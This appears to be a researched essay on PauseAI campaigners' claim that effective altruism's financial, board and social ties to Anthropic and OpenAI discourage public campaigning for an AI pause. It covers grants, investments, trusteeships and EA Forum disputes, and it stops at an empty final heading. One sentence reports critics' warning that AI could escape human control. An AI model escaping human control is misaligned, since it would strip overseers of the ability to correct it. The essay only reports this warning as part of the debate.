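# Pause campaigners' claim that effective altruism's ties to AI companies hold back public advocacy

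## The pause campaign and the ties between effective altruism and AI companies

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement whose members try to find and do what helps others most. Many of them came to think that advanced AI might kill everyone, and quite a few went to work at the companies building it. Campaigners who want to halt AI development, especially Holly Elmore of PauseAI US, argue that EA institutions are now so closely tied to Anthropic and OpenAI through money, jobs and friendships that they hold back from campaigning publicly against either company.

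Most of the ties are on the public record, but several ended years ago, and Elmore gets at least one important number badly wrong.

### Effective altruism and its institutions

Forlini (2026), in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, traces the movement to 2009, when the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can. Its members pledge at least a tenth of their income to the charities they judge most effective. AI became prominent in the movement later. Forlini writes that effective altruists joined OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind because they believed AI could do enormous good but, without better ways of controlling it, had a good chance of destroying humanity. Many of them considered taking a job at an AI company the altruistic choice.

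Four institutions are relevant to the campaigners' claim. Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until late 2025, is the largest EA-aligned grantmaker. Most of its money comes from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It has directed more than $8 billion since 2014 to global health, animal welfare, AI safety and the EA community itself, according to *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026). The Centre for Effective Altruism runs the movement's main conferences and supports its local groups. 80,000 Hours gives career advice and keeps a job board. The EA Forum is the website where members debate publicly, and much of the dispute over the AI companies has taken place there.

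### The pause groups

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. GPT-4 was then OpenAI's newest model. No laboratory stopped, but a campaign took its name from the letter. Elmore wants to go much further than a six-month pause, with an international treaty that halts the development of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general models, everywhere until it is safe to continue.

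*Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026) distinguishes between PauseAI, PauseAI US and Stop AI, which outsiders often confuse. Joep Meindertsma founded PauseAI in Utrecht in May 2023 and staged its first protest outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels. It now has chapters in many countries, and its chief executive since late 2025 has been Maxime Fournes, a former machine learning engineer (PauseAI, *Meet our new CEO, Maxime Fournes*). Elmore leads PauseAI US, a separate organisation. Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter founded Stop AI in 2024. Both had been involved in PauseAI and wanted to use illegal civil disobedience, which PauseAI rules out. "I kicked them out," Elmore told Goldman. Stop AI has since said that it removed both men in 2025 and that it keeps to non-violence.

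Elmore came to the campaign from inside EA. She organised for the movement at Harvard, where she took a PhD in evolutionary biology, and later worked as a researcher at Rethink Priorities, a think tank close to the movement. In a 2026 interview with the podcaster Liron Shapira, *Let's CALL OUT the AI Doom “Enablers” Joining OpenAI & Anthropic*, she said Open Philanthropy was the think tank's main client, which gave her an inside view of how the grantmaker took up new causes. In *Holly Elmore*, a short first-person profile from the Future of Life Institute, she says that after the pause letter she saw an approach that nobody was trying. At first that meant protests at company offices in San Francisco. By 2026 she had moved to Washington, where PauseAI US puts more effort into getting constituents to talk to their elected representatives.

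### Money

The oldest large payment was a 2017 grant from Open Philanthropy to OpenAI of $30 million over three years. Holden Karnofsky, who then ran Open Philanthropy, joined OpenAI's board. OpenAI was a non-profit at the time, so Open Philanthropy received no shares. When it published the grant, Open Philanthropy disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were its technical advisers and that Karnofsky was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. The grant ended years ago. Moskovitz fell out with OpenAI's leaders as it became more commercial, according to a New York Times report that Jacobine (2026) reproduces at length in *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy*.

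EA donors became shareholders in Anthropic. Seven former OpenAI employees, led by the Amodei siblings, founded the company in 2021. Several former employees told Nolan (2026, *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*) that the founders did so chiefly because they thought OpenAI's leadership was not taking safety seriously enough. In May 2021, Anthropic (2021) announced a founding round of $124 million, led by Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a long-standing funder of AI safety work. Other investors included Moskovitz, James McClave, Eric Schmidt and the Center for Emerging Risk Research. The company did not publish how much each investor contributed.

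Elmore has put Moskovitz's share far higher, telling Shapira that he gave either $500 million or $700 million to start Anthropic. That cannot be right, because the whole round came to about a quarter of her lower figure, and Moskovitz was one of several investors, not the lead.

Her numbers resemble some real ones, which may explain the mistake. Anthropic's second round, in 2022, raised $580 million and brought the total to $704 million. An EA donor did invest about half a billion dollars, but it was Sam Bankman-Fried, the head of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and then one of the movement's biggest backers. Anthropic named him as the leader of that round and listed Tallinn, but not Moskovitz, among the other investors. Elmore's broader point, that people close to EA supplied much of Anthropic's early capital, is therefore much better supported than her figure.

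FTX collapsed in November 2022, and its bankruptcy estate sold its Anthropic shares in 2024. It is unclear how much of his stake Tallinn still holds. A spokesman told the New York Times, in the report that Jacobine reproduces, that Moskovitz and Tuna moved their whole stake into a non-profit in early 2025 so that they would not profit personally from selling it. That stake would now be worth billions. Moskovitz had also been a non-voting board observer. He now says that he and Tuna invested "to promote safety, not racing", and that Anthropic and every other frontier company should slow down.

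The transfer addresses personal gain, but campaigners could reply that it may not remove a financial interest in Anthropic's success, because a charity that holds Anthropic shares has more to give away when the price rises. The spokesman declined to name the charity.

### Board seats and the Long-Term Benefit Trust

Elmore also told Shapira that Open Philanthropy had two seats on OpenAI's board, those of Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, but the 2017 grant brought only one, which Karnofsky held until he gave it up in 2021. Toner, who had earlier worked at Open Philanthropy, joined the board that year. McCauley had been a director since 2018 and was for a time a trustee of the British charity that housed the Centre for Effective Altruism and 80,000 Hours. Both had links to EA, but neither seat belonged to Open Philanthropy. In November 2023 they and two other directors voted to dismiss Sam Altman,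 OpenAI's chief executive. Toner and McCauley left the board when Altman returned a few days later.

Anthropic's link to effective altruism was through an unusual body called the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Its trustees own no shares in the company and receive none of its profits, and existing trustees choose new ones in consultation with the company. Through a special class of stock, the Trust can generally elect and remove a majority of the board, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before the company sold shares to the public.

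Zach Robinson had been a trustee since the Trust's founding in 2023 when he became chief executive of the Centre for Effective Altruism. For about two years, the head of the movement's central organisation helped choose who would oversee a frontier AI company. Two fellow trustees also had links to GiveWell, the charity evaluator from which Open Philanthropy grew. Neil Buddy Shah had been a managing director there, and Kanika Bahl runs Evidence Action, which GiveWell has long supported. But neither of the directors the Trust appointed in those years was an EA figure. Jay Kreps runs a software company, and Reed Hastings co-founded Netflix.

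This tie has mostly ended. In January Anthropic (2026) announced that Robinson and Bahl had finished their terms. When the economist Ben Bernanke joined later in the year, Anthropic listed the other trustees as Richard Fontaine, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Shah, who chairs the Trust. Of the four, only Shah has a background in EA institutions.

The Trust also has less power than its control of the board suggests. A single share gives the seven founders 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust.

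### People, and what Anthropic's leaders said about them

Karnofsky connects more of these institutions than anyone else. He co-founded GiveWell and Open Philanthropy, sat on OpenAI's board, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and has worked at Anthropic since January 2025. Others have also moved from Open Philanthropy to Anthropic, including the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. *The Moral Critic of the AI Industry* takes his departure from Open Philanthropy in November 2025 as its starting point.

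Nolan reports that most of Anthropic's early employees came from the AI safety community, and many from EA. Dario Amodei was an early signatory of the Giving What We Can pledge and once wrote a guest post for GiveWell's blog. Anthropic now has more than 5,000 employees, so people with that background presumably make up a smaller share than they did.

When Wired asked about Anthropic's ties to effective altruism in 2025, Daniela Amodei replied that she was no expert on effective altruism, did not identify with the term and thought it "a bit of an outdated term". Amanda Askell, an early employee who works on Claude's character, said she had met effective altruists at the company but that effective altruism was not a theme of the organisation.

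A post on the EA Forum soon accused Anthropic of a lack of candour. It argued that a reader who knew only what the company's leaders had said would think its connection to effective altruism was slight, and it listed the early investors, the pledges, the founders' promise to give away most of their shares, and the trustees. The post did not object to the leaders declining the effective altruist label.

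Some commenters defended the two women. One argued that a pledge signed more than ten years earlier, when EA was a different community, is weak evidence of what a person identifies with today. An Anthropic employee who does identify with EA found the quotations misleading in isolation and would not have said them. But the employee thought it very hard to come across well in an interview with a journalist looking for damaging quotes.

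I think the dates alone support the critics. Robinson was still a trustee when the interview appeared, and Karnofsky had joined the staff that January. Both women could have acknowledged this without calling Anthropic an EA company, which it wasn't. But a few sentences from two people cannot establish a policy of concealment.

### After the share sale

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. The sale raised $81.3 billion, and a private placement raised another $26 billion, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). Donors close to effective altruism funded Anthropic's start, and people at Anthropic may now fund much of the movement's work.

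Anthropic's seven founders say they will give away 80% of their shares, a commitment worth $112 billion at the offering price, Pollard reports. The company also matches employees' gifts of shares with shares of its own, and plans to put 5% of its stock into a public benefit fund. The offering valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion, but by late November Nolan put its value closer to $1 trillion, which would reduce the founders' pledge to roughly $75 billion.

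Nobody knows how much of the new AI money will reach EA causes. Semafor's *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* describes Coefficient Giving as a favourite of Anthropic executives and, along with OpenAI's foundation, one of the two main channels through which the money should flow. Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, thinks Coefficient Giving might grow a lot but doesn't expect it to dominate. Some of the money will certainly go elsewhere. According to remarks by the US Treasury secretary that Pollard cites, at least one founder plans to donate to Trump Accounts, a savings programme for American children. Many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027.

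## The campaigners' case that these ties discourage public pressure

Elmore first made the case at length in a September 2023 essay on the EA Forum, though money was only a small part of her argument. She wanted to explain why people who thought AI might kill everyone did so little to warn the public, and her explanation was mostly historical. Until ChatGPT came out, she argued, AI risk lay outside the Overton window, the range of proposals that the public treats as acceptable to discuss, and anyone who took it to a politician risked looking like a crank. So people who worried about AI did technical research or tried to gain quiet influence in companies and governments. The research also suited them, since many had technical training and liked technical problems.

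In Elmore's view, that obstacle was gone by 2023. In the week after the pause letter, YouGov found that 58% to 61% of American adults supported a pause, depending on the wording. Rethink Priorities repeated the poll and got 51%. She thought the movement had an opportunity that almost nobody was using.

### The comparison with animal advocacy

Elmore described the gap in terms that effective altruists had already applied to animal campaigns. Inside game means seeking change by working within an institution, and outside game means putting public pressure on it from outside. Animal advocacy has plenty of both. The Humane League wins welfare commitments from food companies, and it also holds protests and attacks companies such as Tyson Foods on social media. Direct Action Everywhere is more radical, and Elmore gave the example of activists breaking into a factory farm at night, taking animals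 out and filming the conditions. The risk of such a break-in gives a company a reason to settle with the Humane League. The attacks on Tyson don't seem to hinder the Good Food Institute, which can celebrate the company's investment in a start-up growing meat without slaughter.

This is an example of a radical flank effect, the effect (good or bad) that a movement's most confrontational members have on its moderates. Elmore expected it to help moderates in AI. Several people had told her they would rather see "a Humane League for AI" than the protests she was proposing, and she pointed out that the Humane League itself holds protests. Her evidence was examples from a field she knew well. They make the effect plausible, but we can't tell from them how large it is or how often it hurts moderates instead.

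The comparison also has a weakness that ended up helping her later argument. The Humane League's staff don't draw salaries from Tyson or need its permission to do their work. In AI, much of the work of influencing companies from the inside is done by their employees or depends on access that the companies can withdraw. If so, the inside and outside approaches may not complement each other as well as they do in animal advocacy, because insiders have something to lose when outsiders attack the companies.

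Elmore had already warned in the 2023 essay that AI safety could fall to industry capture, in which people meant to check an industry come to serve its interests, often without noticing. In her view, spending time inside the companies or relying on them for a paycheck could be enough to cause it. She saw early signs in ideas she thought the field accepted too easily, for instance that AI would turn out safe because earlier technologies had, or that only the companies' own models could solve alignment, the problem of getting AI to act as people intend. She also predicted that much of the influence effective altruists hoped to gain by helping the companies would never come, since the companies didn't need them.

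But she concluded that public pressure would help the insiders by giving them more bargaining power. If voters were angry enough, she suggested, companies might beg independent evaluators to test their models, and the evaluators would no longer have to worry about being refused access.

### From history to motive

A few months later, she gave both explanations in *Holly Elmore on AI Pause Advocacy*, an interview with The Inside View recorded in early 2024. She still said the closeness between safety people and AI companies made sense to anyone who had watched it develop. She also asked listeners to imagine climate activists and oil executives dating each other and going to the same parties. The companies, she said, had "captured the people who cared about it and gotten them on team OpenAI."

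Elmore still hoped at that point to persuade people who worked at AI companies. In the same interview, she described a protest planned for 12 February 2024 at OpenAI's San Francisco office, timed so that protesters could talk to employees as they left. The protest was about OpenAI dropping a ban on military work and taking the Pentagon as a client. (The ban had been in OpenAI's usage policy, not its charter as Elmore first said, and she later corrected her press material.) The protesters planned to use the line "OpenAI is nothing without its people", which staff had posted in support of Altman a few months before, and to tell employees that they could leave or "agitate from within".

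The protest further distanced PauseAI US from EA. One participant thought the mistake about the charter had misled people and wanted the EA community to have some check on such actions. Elmore replied that she had made an honest error, and that PauseAI US was not an EA organisation and did not need the movement's approval.

By June 2025 she had a moral explanation, which she gave in a short post on the Forum: "There's a serious courage problem in Effective Altruism." She said she was bothered by the fear she saw in people when they considered opposing the companies, not by their having a different theory of how to bring about change. She accused many of them of caring more about belonging to a tech elite than about what happened to the world. Later in the thread, she narrowed the charge to people in the San Francisco Bay Area and Washington, especially those who worked for Anthropic, helped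 oversee it or decided on grants. She said effective altruists elsewhere might well dislike the companies but had little influence.

She also posted a farewell to the Forum. For years she had called it deluded to think that an employee could change an AI company from within, and she now decided she had been making the same mistake with EA. She would no longer be friends with anyone who worked at an AI company, although she offered to help people leave one. She wrote that she had tried not to think of effective altruists as part of the enemy, but that the movement had become part of it.

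She raised the subject again in late 2025, during the Forum's annual vote on which charities should share a pot of donations. She claimed that Open Philanthropy had turned down pause advocacy in 2023 because doing so served Anthropic's interests, that it had lied to her about its reasons, and that many others had followed its lead. She predicted that EA would split into a wing that openly favoured the AI industry and one that opposed it, mostly through public campaigning.

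Elmore moved from the first explanation to the last by elimination, which was reasonable but did not rule out other causes. If effective altruists avoided campaigning only because the public wasn't ready, they should have started once it was. She expected that but saw far less of it than she had hoped, if any, so she looked for another cause. Her own essay had listed other possible causes: campaigning might turn AI into a partisan issue, and a pause might backfire through hardware overhang. The worry is that if governments limit the computing power used for training while algorithms keep improving, the first large training run afterwards could produce a sudden and dangerous jump in capabilities.

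Such objections stayed much the same between 2023 and 2025, but she came to take them as evidence about the people who raised them. In 2023 she called overhang the one major potential harm of a pause and said it could conceivably make a pause too dangerous, though on balance she thought it would not. In early 2024 she found it "theoretically appealing" to delay a pause until just before AI became dangerous, but a terrible idea in practice because nobody could know when that was. In the June 2025 thread she said that most people who argued about timing were apologists for the industry, and she put hardware overhang in the same category.

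### How the ties might keep people quiet

Elmore has never listed the possible influences, and they could affect quite different people. A grantmaker might protect a company it has a stake in, while a student might copy the opinions of people she admires.

Elmore's most direct claim is that Open Philanthropy wanted Anthropic to win and so kept its money away from campaigns for a pause. Any charity that got most of its income from Open Philanthropy would then have a reason to stay quiet, whatever its staff believed. Elmore says PauseAI US has a healthier mix of funders than most EA charities, which would make it less affected. She offered no document to show the motive, and the refusal alone proves little, since a funder with no connection to Anthropic might also think protests a poor use of money. Internal records of the decision would be much better evidence. So would a pattern in the grants,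 for instance if money went to campaigns against other companies but never against Anthropic, or if only funders with shares in Anthropic turned the campaigners down.

Career prospects affect many more people, because the companies have far more hopeful applicants than employees. A supportive commenter on the late 2025 post argued that anyone who wants a mid-six-figure salary at Anthropic will be tempted to ignore PauseAI and avoid making a fuss. The same commenter attacked 80,000 Hours for advertising safety jobs at Anthropic and OpenAI, and said that people who took them were being used for "safetywashing", or making dangerous development look responsible. Current employees also have equity, and Elmore told Shapira that people with shares in either company are, at some level, hoping that it wins.

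The best testimony on this point came from a former OpenAI employee, who replied to the June 2025 post that they had struggled personally with courage, particularly at the company. The employee wrote that peer pressure, money and status strongly affect people, including those who think they are immune. This is one person's firsthand account. A more general test would be to follow the same people before, during and after their time at a company. Comparing employees with outsiders would not be enough, because people who take a job at Anthropic presumably already had a higher opinion of it.

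Friendship can discourage public criticism even when no money is involved. Someone who has shared a house or a local group with people now at Anthropic may agree that the company is reckless and still find it painful to say so in public. Elmore thinks this reluctance makes the choice to join an AI company too comfortable. "It should hurt to work with AI companies," she wrote in the June 2025 thread, and she refused to socialise with their employees partly to stop treating them as colleagues in safety. This social pressure applies mainly to the Bay Area, where the social circles overlap most. One reader of her farewell post thought that conformity and fear of social risk were the major reason there was not more vocal opposition to working at the companies. The reader disagreed with her overall, though not confidently, so this agreement counts for more than an ally's would. It would help to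 know whether people who share the same view of the companies criticise them more freely when they have no friends there.

The role of status is harder to identify. In the 2024 interview, Elmore said that many people in tech find protests embarrassing and associate them with a different political tribe. In their view, she said, a smart person makes enough money or arranges a private deal and never has to stand outside with a sign. She gave Shapira another example, the reception of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Yudkowsky founded LessWrong, a discussion site whose users overlap with EA, and Elmore had expected its members to promote his book. She said they seemed more excited by critiques written in their own style, and she concluded that they wanted the problem to stay technical and within the reach of elites. Shapira shared her disappointment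 but also gave the LessWrong team's answer that the site exists to discuss new ideas and doesn't promote books.

The LessWrong case shows that a dispute about taste or purpose can easily look like one about status. Elmore's late 2025 post made the charge even harder to test, because she also described demands for rigour as a way to avoid thinking about a pause. That may be true of some people, but if ignoring PauseAI and asking it for evidence both count as signs of bad motive, it is hard to see how a sincere critic's behaviour could count against the theory. A fairer test would ask whether embarrassment keeps people who already support a pause from saying so.

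Fear of losing access is easier to observe. In 2023, Elmore gave the example of the Alignment Research Center, which was then testing companies' models for dangerous abilities. From private conversations, she believed that it felt it had to cooperate with the companies to see their models. Technical researchers do face this pressure, though volunteers who phone members of Congress do not. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* reports that training a frontier model in 2025 took more than 100,000 specialised chips and hundreds of millions of dollars, and that only the developers can fully examine the top models. David Krueger told Transformer that many researchers feel they have to work in industry if they want to study them.

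Elmore also had better evidence about access than an inference about motives. She told The Inside View that people who didn't necessarily disagree with her about a pause had asked her to be less confrontational because she might damage another organisation's relationship with the companies. If her account is right, these people were discouraging public pressure and giving access as the reason. This doesn't show that anyone was corrupt, because evaluators need access to a model to evaluate it. The important question is what organisations achieve with that access, and whether they soften their public findings to keep it.

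Deference could explain how a few well-connected people might affect thousands who have no ties to AI companies. Elmore argued in late 2025 that the people at the top of EA decide whom to fund and whom to treat as an expert, and that others then adopt their views. Some of those people have since moved to the companies. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) describes leading the team that examined the beliefs about AI behind the grantmaker's priorities. Elmore called him a sellout for moving to Anthropic.

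In the June 2025 thread, a commenter cited Carl Shulman, a researcher whom many effective altruists respect, as thinking a pause would increase risk. Elmore answered that Shulman had told her he meant a pause by one country or company acting alone. The commenter then quoted Shulman at length. Shulman had said that a binding agreement among the great powers might be different, which supports Elmore, but also that an early pause had large political drawbacks and that a later one would do more good. Elmore replied that anyone who really wanted to help would not be waiting for Shulman's permission. The commenter's reliance on a respected figure fits the idea of deference, but Shulman had given reasons, and those needed an answer whoever repeated them. A shift in opinion soon after a leader or funder changed position, without any new argument, would be stronger evidence of deference.

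Elmore thinks the effect also reinforces itself. She complained that effective altruists stayed away from her protests and then cited the small crowds as a reason to dismiss a pause.

### "Good" companies and other critics

These influences matter most for a company that people already trust. In her farewell post, Elmore reminded readers that many who now thought of Anthropic as a friend had once thought the same of OpenAI. In late 2025 she attacked the story that Anthropic builds frontier AI reluctantly, because somebody worse would otherwise do it first. She predicted that this story would eventually collapse. Felix De Simone, who works with her at PauseAI US, also objected to treating some of the companies as the "good guys". On this view, the more responsible a company looks, the better it is at recruiting people who would otherwise campaign against it.

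The objection has spread well beyond the pause groups. The day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety announced in a press release, *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), that it had signed a public statement against the company's safety branding. The signatories accused Anthropic of racing to build self-improving AI while warning that it could escape human control. This accusation concerns what Anthropic says and does, and doesn't depend on the company's ties to EA.

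Several of Elmore's supporters on the Forum accepted much of her diagnosis but drew a softer conclusion. A technical researcher was deeply disappointed by Bay Area collaboration with the companies but still worked with them when it improved safety. The researcher also complained that policy professionals were afraid to mention extinction or a pause, and warned that if people never express an opinion while seeking power, no one will listen to them once they have it. Another commenter, who had given PauseAI $30,000 partly because of Elmore's earlier essays, thought it unwise to dismiss such donors. A third recalled that in 2019 EA had more enthusiastic volunteers than it could use, and thought grassroots campaigning should have been an option for them. That commenter blamed the lost opportunity as much on the movement's failure to find a use for ordinary members as on anyone's shares in Anthropic.

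Like Elmore, Connor Williams (2026) argues in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* that the movement has grown too close to AI companies. The article appeared in the online magazine AI Frontiers on 19 November 2026, the day of Anthropic's stock market debut. Williams also argues that the movement has become too open to handing the future to AI, and wants humanists to take the lead instead.

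The second charge is about values, and the ties can't fully explain it. Someone with no friends, shares or job prospects at Anthropic could still welcome a future run by AI, and cutting all of EA's ties to the companies would not change that person's mind. Elmore voiced a similar suspicion to Shapira, saying that some people with equity may be hoping to bring about the singularity, a point at which AI transforms the world beyond recognition. In late 2025 she still expected many effective altruists to agree with her eventually, and said that PauseAI would welcome them whether or not they continued to call themselves effective altruists.

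## Replies from effective altruist organisations and members

The organisations that Elmore accuses have said very little in reply. Most replies came from individuals on the EA Forum, who spoke for themselves and often disagreed with one another.

Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) does not seem to have responded publicly to her charge that it refused to fund pause advocacy for Anthropic's sake and lied about its reasons. The closest thing to an explanation is a staff member's Forum comment from December 2023, which carried an "extra-heavy" disclaimer that the opinions were personal. Another user had pointed out that Open Philanthropy didn't appear to fund the main groups campaigning on AI, and that nobody outside the organisation knew why.

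The staff member was unsure about Elmore and PauseAI. One protest seemed good because the campaigners had given Meta employees copies of a research paper that might start a useful conversation inside the company. Making the public aware of the danger also seemed really good. Calling for a pause was harder to judge, since the public appeared to like the idea but it might backfire with the experts whom policymakers trust. The staff member worried that these activists sometimes overstated or simplified their claims, and thought advocates should avoid making enemies where they could, so that AI safety stayed fairly bipartisan and didn't further alienate machine learning researchers or people who work on AI bias.

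None of those reasons depends on Anthropic. The staff member even hoped that people with a strong record in animal campaigns would try similar methods on AI, which is close to what Elmore had proposed three months earlier.

Another passage gives the campaigners more support. ControlAI, a separate campaign group, had attacked responsible scaling policies, in which a company sets its own safety conditions for building more capable models. Anthropic had published the first such policy that September. The staff member thought ControlAI should have called the policies insufficient rather than safetywashing, because the harsher charge might discourage companies from adopting them. A funder can sincerely believe this, but it means softening public criticism of companies in the hope that they will behave better.

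Elmore has also given two different accounts of the refusal. In June 2025, in the thread on *Holly_Elmore's Quick takes*, she complained that people denied her grant applications because protests weren't to their taste. Later that year, in *Thoughts on my relationship to EA*, she blamed Anthropic's interests instead. The 2023 comment fits the first account better, though one employee's opinions aren't enough to establish why the organisation refused.

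Open Philanthropy could have made this easier to check. The staff member conceded that it had published less of its thinking on advocacy than would be ideal, and said an increasingly adversarial environment limited how open it could be without undermining its partners' work. Its research on AI risk aimed to be more open. Carlsmith recalls that his team wanted thoughtful outsiders, even those who didn't trust Open Philanthropy's staff, to be able to follow the team's reasoning and point out its mistakes. Explaining its decisions on pause advocacy publicly in the same way would be a good answer to Elmore.

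In 2024 Raymond Arnold, who works on LessWrong, asked 80,000 Hours to remove OpenAI from its job board. The person running the board answered that listing a job did not mean endorsing the employer. They added that 80,000 Hours had lost confidence in OpenAI and now listed only safety and security jobs there. This reply doesn't address the late 2025 complaint about safetywashing, which was about the safety jobs themselves.

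The Centre for Effective Altruism does not seem to have published a position on its links to Anthropic, despite Robinson's time as a trustee.

### The Forum team's warning

The Centre had one indirect exchange with Elmore, through the EA Forum moderation it pays for. This happened in the June 2025 thread, after a commenter quoted Carl Shulman on the timing of a pause. Elmore told the commenter, who had not yet given a personal view of a pause, that he was looking for permission to stay on a "corrupt be-the-problem strategy".

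A member of the Forum team then intervened, expressing personal support for Elmore's work but saying that accusing someone like this without evidence made the Forum a less safe place for important discussions. The team member suggested that Elmore step back from the thread and any others that frustrated her, and listed things the team considered broadly fine, including holding powerful people accountable, raising problems in EA that others were afraid to raise, and accusing a person or organisation of harm with some evidence. To explain its concern, the team quoted *Some moderation team principles*, by Lizka and another former staff member, which describes the ideal Forum as a "refuge of sanity".

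Elmore replied that the Forum was not a safe space for her. She wrote that she was one of its top posters of all time and had met "snobby discouragement" on everything since she started working on a pause. The general theme, she said, was that advocacy wasn't clever enough for effective altruists, and a secondary theme was that people wanted to work for AI companies. She said she would stop commenting because she wanted to keep her account.

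By late 2025 she remembered the warning as broader than it was. The moderators had objected to an accusation against one person and had explicitly allowed criticism of the movement. She wrote that they had reprimanded her for being upset that many effective altruists were "the problem", and that she felt they had basically told her not to make her case if it made people feel bad. She added that the Forum had curated one of her posts the same week.

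Still, the Forum's norms probably make Elmore's case harder to argue than her opponents'. She claims that money and friendship have distorted people's judgement, which is hard to say without questioning anyone's motives. In a comment on another thread, collected in the EA Forum's *Moderator Comments*, the moderator JP Addison did not rule out that motives can be relevant but cautioned that discussing them immediately becomes personal. A critic can avoid some of this by writing about institutions and their records, as Elmore sometimes did, though not in the remark that brought the warning.

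### Blaming the whole movement

Some of the people most annoyed by Elmore's posts already supported her cause. Under her farewell post, *Influence from within on AI doesn't work so bye bye*, one PauseAI donor agreed that some effective altruists were making extinction more likely by working on AI development and should stop, but thought it unfair to blame everyone else. Another commenter cited a survey of Forum users in which only 5% wanted to accelerate AI. A third replied that the survey was beside the point because Elmore was mainly criticising people who fear the companies' technology but stay friendly with them.

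She answered the donors in *You can just leave EA*. She asked whether the label still describes people who have to keep distinguishing themselves from other effective altruists. In her view, a core community runs the movement through its money, materials and trends, and anyone who benefits from the name has to accept some responsibility for what that core does. She said that during her time at Rethink Priorities, pleasing Open Philanthropy was a huge concern that affected how clearly she could think.

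That last detail is the most valuable part of the post because it is firsthand testimony from someone who admits that a funder influenced her. Her argument about the label is weaker. One member replied that they used it because they were committed to finding the best way to help others and had been impressed by effective altruists working on global development. Such a person could give up the label without changing anything about AI policy, and it is hard to see how they are complicit.

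In late 2025 a reader suggested that Elmore test whether her anger was working by checking if her donors had come through her recent angry posts or her earlier, more substantive ones. She took this as a threat to stop caring about AI if she was rude, and said he couldn't withdraw support he was already withholding. Another commenter pointed out that the reader had worked with her colleague De Simone on a project arguing for grassroots outreach to Congress, and was the kind of person she might want to hire.

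But the anger attracts some people. One commenter thought it appealed to those who still cared about AI but were tired of EA's norms and professionalisation. Elmore quotes another example in *Read “The moral critic of the AI industry”*. Mordechai Rorvig, who interviewed her for the magazine Foom, had felt that Carlsmith deserved some understanding for joining Anthropic, but her reaction made him ask whether he had been too forgiving.

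Elmore also wants PauseAI to include people who may never have heard of effective altruism, such as those who worry about losing their jobs or about companies using artists' work. A Forum commenter agreed that some distance from effective altruism would help, since too much EA influence could make the wider campaign look like astroturf. That is a good reason to keep the organisations separate, but it doesn't require telling sympathetic effective altruists that they are part of the enemy.

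### Strategy and odds

A commenter on the late 2025 post suggested that people might simply disagree about how well a pause movement would work, how much useful safety work was possible inside the companies, and how likely AI was to kill everyone. These questions were so uncertain, in the commenter's view, that reasonable people would reach very different conclusions. The commenter accepted that incentives could matter but thought it a mistake to treat the question as settled.

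At least one critic's objection can be explained without any tie to Anthropic. He wrote that the end of the world was very unlikely, though worth attention, and that Elmore hadn't convinced him otherwise. Coefficient Giving had never funded him, and he didn't think he would try to work for an AI company. To someone who thinks the odds of disaster are low, a global halt looks like a very expensive precaution.

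Elmore replied that the disagreement was more fundamental. In her experience, effective altruists assumed that AI safety meant staying on good terms with the companies, and most of their reasons for dismissing a pause concerned reputation and access. She also thought they wrongly treated anything short of a full international pause as failure. She called a pause campaign a strategy that "works at all doses", because she thought public pressure would help many smaller safety measures by moving the Overton window.

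The commenter who answered Elmore agreed that building a large movement would be a big win even without a full pause, and said many other effective altruists would agree too. They also asked how PauseAI measured its wins and costs, and why Elmore was so confident if it had no numbers. Advocacy is hard to measure, so a lack of figures would not prove much against it, but Elmore was asking people to move money and careers towards it, so it was normal to want some evidence of results.

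Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in *Richard Ngo's Shortform* that the disagreement was much more about "vibes and culture" than substance, and that he too would like AI development to slow down. He asked people to think about how advocating pauses affects the community's culture and reasoning, but did not ask them to stop. This partly supports Elmore's long-held suspicion that effective altruists disliked the style of campaigning more than its aims. It gives less support to the idea that they were protecting a company.

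### When to ask for a pause

Carl Shulman preferred to delay a pause because he thought a voluntary one at that time could use up a limited willingness to pause. Without an agreement between the great powers, he favoured measures that kept later options open. He liked a then-recent US executive order that required developers to report the training of powerful new models to the government, because officials could watch for danger and step in as evidence appeared. He also thought intense work on alignment and government supervision of the companies were better uses of effort than an early pause.

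The commenter who quoted him added as a reason that society may get only one chance at a pause, and that using it before AI had sped up AI development tenfold would be worse than using it after. In the commenter's view, campaigners could build support and draft legislation now but ask for the pause to begin at some threshold or trigger. Asking too early might also lose people who would have supported a later pause.

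Elmore rejected nearly all of this. She wrote that to get a pause at any time, "you have to start asking now". She thought the idea would become more popular as people got used to it, so asking early would increase later support. On the risk of losing allies, she said that only the AI industry and EA disliked the idea, and that they were threatening to withdraw support campaigners had never had.

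Elmore makes a strong case for preparation. A treaty would take years to negotiate, and people won't suddenly support one in an emergency if they have never heard of it. But the commenter had already accepted this by proposing to build the field and draft laws now, and a campaign can start today and still ask for a halt that takes effect at a trigger. It is still unclear whether anyone could recognise the right moment, and whether a failed early attempt would make the next one harder. There is no direct evidence for the view on Shulman's side that a pause is a one-time opportunity, or for Elmore's view that support only grows.

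### Working inside the companies

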